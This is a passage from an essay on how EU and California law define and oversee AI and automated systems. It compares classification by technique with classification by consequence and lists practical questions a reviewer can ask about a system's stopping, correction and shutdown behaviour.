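The European Commission's guidelines do not separate AI systems from other software very cleanly. They list search methods among the techniques that can make something an AI system, but their examples of systems outside the definition include a chess program that searches ahead with a hand-written scoring rule. That description fits Deep Blue fairly well. The guidelines also count expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, but later mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". The Commission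 does warn against applying the definition mechanically. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the definition means.

A thermostat and MCAS would probably fall outside the definition. A retry loop that calls a language model would almost certainly fall inside it because of the model. The decision trees that VIPER copies from trained networks are harder to classify. The Commission interprets the requirement to infer as referring to how people build a system, so a tree derived from training would presumably count. The same tree might not count if an engineer had written it by hand. Like Butlin, the Commission would then treat two systems with identical behaviour differently because of their histories.

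The European Union amended the AI Act in July 2026, but the changes to Article 3 concern safety components and company sizes. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the definition of an AI system did not change, so the guidelines still interpret the same definition.

The amendment uses the consequences of failure to decide which AI systems are safety components. An AI system used only for convenience or efficiency generally isn't one, but it becomes one if its failure would endanger health and safety. The amended Act also has separate data rules for high-risk AI systems developed without model training, so a system can count as high-risk AI without having learned anything. But these rules apply only to AI systems, and a purely hand-written controller may not qualify as one, however dangerous its failure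 would be.

### Laws that look at what a system does

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects on them, with some exceptions. Thomas Helbing's legal commentary, *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, explains that even simple if-then decisions can qualify, such as those a cash machine makes. The test is whether a person takes any further part in the decision, regardless of how complex the program is.

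This kind of law still has to define where a system begins and ends. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored how likely people were to repay their debts, and lenders used the scores to decide whom to lend to. Boardman and Lölfing explain in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* that, under the CJEU's ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), producing the score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. This applies even though the lender decides whether to make the loan. Otherwise, dividing the work between two companies could have left a person with less protection than if one company had done all of it.

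Article 22 could still change, because in 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it along with other parts of the GDPR. An early compromise text from the member states appeared to drop the proposed changes to the article's structure, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups. In October 2026, White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states had agreed on a negotiating position for the wider package but the European Parliament had not.

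California takes a similarly broad view of pricing software. The California Legislature's *AB-325 Cartwright Act* (2025) defines a common pricing algorithm as "any methodology" that two or more persons use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices or other commercial terms. A shared spreadsheet could qualify if it used competitors' prices. The law forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or while coercing someone to adopt the recommended price. Pillsbury, a law firm, calls the definition sweeping and lists both rule-based and machine-learning pricing as types of pricing algorithm.

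But the law doesn't cover every program that raises prices. Paul, Weiss' *California restricts use of common pricing algorithms* quotes a legislative analysis according to which businesses that use their own proprietary tools "remain unaffected". These provisions probably wouldn't cover the shop that automatically undercut its rival by 5% if it used its own program, even though customers of both shops paid more. They may also not cover separate Q-learning programs that settle on high prices without any agreement between their owners. The law restricts shared pricing algorithms and coercion, so in this respect it treats hand-written and learned pricing alike.

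### Classifying by technique or by consequence

The best argument for classifying systems by technique is that it is easy. A developer usually knows whether a product contains a trained network long before anyone knows what the product will do in use. A regulator can check this in development records without measuring goal-directedness or choosing candidate goals. The approach also keeps spreadsheets and simple controllers out of a law meant for AI.

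Technique also matters because learned systems need particular kinds of evidence. An inspector can ask where the training data came from, whether it represented the people the system will affect, and how the system performs on cases outside that data. These questions make little sense for a thermostat, so a law can reasonably require answers to them only for trained systems.

Basing oversight on whether a system is written or learned has a weakness, because that distinction predicts danger poorly. A hand-written rule can crash an aircraft, while a trained network may only sort holiday photographs. Engineers can also turn a learned policy into a short list of if-statements, so a program that looks hand-written may have been learned. In a hybrid, it is often unclear which part a single label should describe. For example, when a written loop makes a language model retry a task, the model is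 learned, but the system's persistence comes from the loop.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, suggest describing agents by their autonomy, their efficacy (how much they can affect their surroundings), the complexity of their goals and how general they are. This gives an overseer a profile of each system that doesn't depend on how it was built. However, they also suggest that agents that merely execute predefined workflows may need little oversight. That is risky as a general rule, because a predefined procedure can control something dangerous, as MCAS did. Such a system should rate high on efficacy, so it would be a mistake to reduce oversight because of low autonomy alone.

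Classifying systems by their consequences is difficult because someone has to predict those consequences, often before the system has been used. Boeing's engineers, for example, underestimated the consequences of MCAS. A broad test can also cover so many harmless systems that inspectors have no time for the dangerous ones.

The likely harm from a system seems to be a better guide than its technique to whether it needs a careful review, while the technique seems more useful for deciding which evidence to ask for. A hand-written brake controller should therefore get a demanding review of its code and sensors, but no questions about training data. A hybrid would need evidence about both its written rules and its learned parts, along with tests of the complete system.

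### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can start by finding out what makes the system stop. A retry loop may stop when its tests pass, when it reaches a spending limit or when a person intervenes. Without a limit, it may keep working on an impossible task, which would cost $144 a day at one ten-cent attempt a minute.

A reviewer can also learn from undoing one of the system's actions in a safe test. The system may leave the correction alone, repeat its action once or repeat it after every correction. The reviewer should check whether the correction itself triggers the next action, as it did when pilots used their trim switches to counter MCAS. They should also repeat the test with a faulty sensor reading, because a system with wrong information can persistently pursue the wrong target.

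To find a system's target, a reviewer can change whatever seems to specify it, such as a set point, a test file or an instruction to a language model, and see whether the behaviour changes to match. If it doesn't, something else is directing the system, such as a preference that training left in the weights or a limit elsewhere in the code. The documentation may describe what the designers wanted without describing what the system responds to.

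Reviewers can learn what each component contributes by switching off one at a time in a simulation. They can test whether the learned policy still avoids the danger without its shield, how often the model succeeds if the loop runs only once, and whether the ordinary controller falls back to a safe set point if the learned part stops sending any. They should repeat these checks after any component changes, because a new language model in an old loop may succeed at tasks that the previous model could never finish.

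The reviewer also needs to know who can change the system and who can stop it. Dias Ferreira distinguishes a mandate, which is revocable permission to act on someone's behalf, from ownership, which includes the power to shut the system down. When a customer gives the mandate but a vendor runs the software, the program may keep running after the customer withdraws permission, until the vendor turns it off.
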